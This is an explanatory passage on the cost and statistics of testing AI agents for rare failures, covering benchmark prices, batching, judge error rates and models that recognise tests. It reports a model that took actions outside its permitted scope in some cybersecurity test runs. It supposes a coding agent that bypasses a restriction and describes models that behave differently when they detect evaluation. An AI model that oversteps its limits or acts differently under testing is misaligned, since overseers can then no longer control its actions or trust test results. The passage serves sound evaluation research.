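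Agents, which work through a task in many steps, cost far more to test, and they also fail only sometimes. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The 95% confidence interval for that failure probability is about 10% to 36%.

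*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collects the costs of running agents on several benchmarks. These costs vary with the model and with the software that connects it to its tools.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Median cost per task | Highest cost per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | $3.26 | $32.00 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | $0.92 | $5.37 |
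| GAIA | General assistance | $0.85 | $17.14 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | $0.44 | $3.61 |

These figures come from a leaderboard that cost about $40,000 to produce, even though it ran each agent only once per benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that its organisers skipped one model on Online Mind2Web because they expected the run to cost about $20,000. Costs have stayed high. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three recent models.

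At $3.26 per run, matching the 75 tests in the nuclear fuel study would cost about $245, matching the 999 in the runway study about $3,300, and matching the 603,384 in the cosmology study nearly $2 million. But a simulator run gives a fairly precise score, while an agent run gives only a pass or a fail, which might change on the next run.

Suppose a developer wants to map when a coding agent bypasses a restriction. The map's axes are how clearly the user stated the restriction and how much the restriction gets in the way of the task. The developer sets the limit at a failure probability of 10% and wants to distinguish 5% from 15% at two standard errors, which takes 36 runs per setting. With 75 settings, as in the fuel study, the map needs 2,700 runs. These cost about $8,800 at the median price for SWE-bench Verified and $86,400 at the highest. Distinguishing 0.5% from 1% instead would take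 90,000 runs across the map and cost $293,000 even at the median price.

A surrogate could lower these figures by sharing results between neighbouring settings, but the budget leaves out the judge and the held-out tests. The price per run is also uncertain, since *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that costs measured on a sample of tasks may not match those of the full benchmark. The same study found that even average accuracies are often too imprecise to compare. In 27 of 35 cases, the data could not confirm that a more expensive agent was more accurate than the next cheaper one.

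### Batches and cheaper scores

Time can limit the developer as much as money. If each run takes half an hour, 2,700 runs one after another take 56 days. If the developer instead followed the fuel study's schedule of 15 starting settings and 20 batches, and ran each batch in parallel, the map would take 21 rounds, or about ten and a half hours.

Batches waste some runs, because the search can't adjust to results within a batch. If an agent fails four of its first six runs at some setting, its failure probability is almost certainly above 10%. At exactly 10%, four or more failures in six would happen about once in 800 tries. If a developer had already started all 36 runs, the other 30 would be practically unnecessary for deciding whether the probability is above 10%. Choosing a varied batch is also harder than it was for the lake, because with pass-or-fail results the search can't update the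 surrogate's uncertainty in advance. A reasonable compromise is to start with about six runs per setting and repeat only those still in doubt.

Testers can also run more tests on the same budget if each score takes less compute. *EarlyEval* predicts from the beginning of an agent's run whether it will succeed, which allows testers to stop early. On three benchmarks, this saved steps and tokens while preserving the agents' success rates and rankings. Testers mapping harmful behaviour could miss serious failures by stopping early, though, because an agent may work normally for an hour and then delete the wrong files.

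Ndzomga's method instead drops tasks, keeping only those that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts solved. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks. Rankings of agents stayed close to those from the full benchmark, but predictions of their scores were less reliable. In one comparison, the share of variance explained fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The filter is unsuitable for finding rare failures because it removes every task that agents usually get right.

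### Mistakes by the judge

More runs make the estimate of how often the judge reports a failure more precise, but they don't correct the judge. Suppose the judge catches a share s of real failures and wrongly flags a share e of acceptable replies. A prompt with a true failure probability of π will then appear to fail at a rate of

sπ + e(1 − π).

With s = 0.76 and e = 0.005, a limit of 1% on the apparent rate corresponds to a true limit of 0.66%, so the region on the map is too large. If e is zero, the true limit becomes 1.3% and the region is too small. If e is 1% or more, every prompt appears to be in the region. Judges may also make more mistakes on some subjects than on others, which would distort the region's shape as well as its size.

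Broadwater and Broadwater had one person check 200 of their judge's decisions, and the person agreed with the judge on 80% of them. The reported rates imply that 17 of the 90 replies the judge had flagged were acceptable, and 23 of the 110 it had passed were failures. If the passed replies in this sample were typical, Qwen's true rate of unsafe replies would be about 25% rather than 7.5%. But they may well not be typical, because the judge had flagged 45% of the sample, far more than in the whole experiment.

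A judge's small error rate matters most when failures are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. The judge used by Angell and colleagues must have a lower error rate than that on some models, because it flagged nothing for 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B.

Importance sampling can magnify the effect of a false alarm. Real failures get tiny weights because the steered model writes them far more often than the original does, while a harmless reply that both models write equally often gets a weight of 1. If the judge wrongly flags one such reply among 1,000, the estimated failure probability rises by 1 in 1,000, which is ten times a true value of 1 in 10,000. Testers should therefore have a person read the flagged replies with the largest weights.

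### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. If so, repeated runs give a more precise estimate of its failure probability under test conditions but leave its behaviour in ordinary use unknown. As cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic found that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The company said little about how this changed the model's behaviour.

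Tests can make the failure region look too large as well as too small. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect a model to behave better when it thinks someone is watching. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

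How often a model recognises a test probably varies from one input to another, which is the bigger problem for a map. Unusual combinations of features are likely to look the most artificial. Suppose a model recognises half of the tests at one end of the map and none at the other, and never fails when it recognises one. The measured failure probabilities would be half the true ones at the first end and correct at the second, so the estimated boundary would shift only where the tests look fake.

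Developers can check for this by comparing the map with the model's behaviour in real use, which requires reliable monitoring. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.
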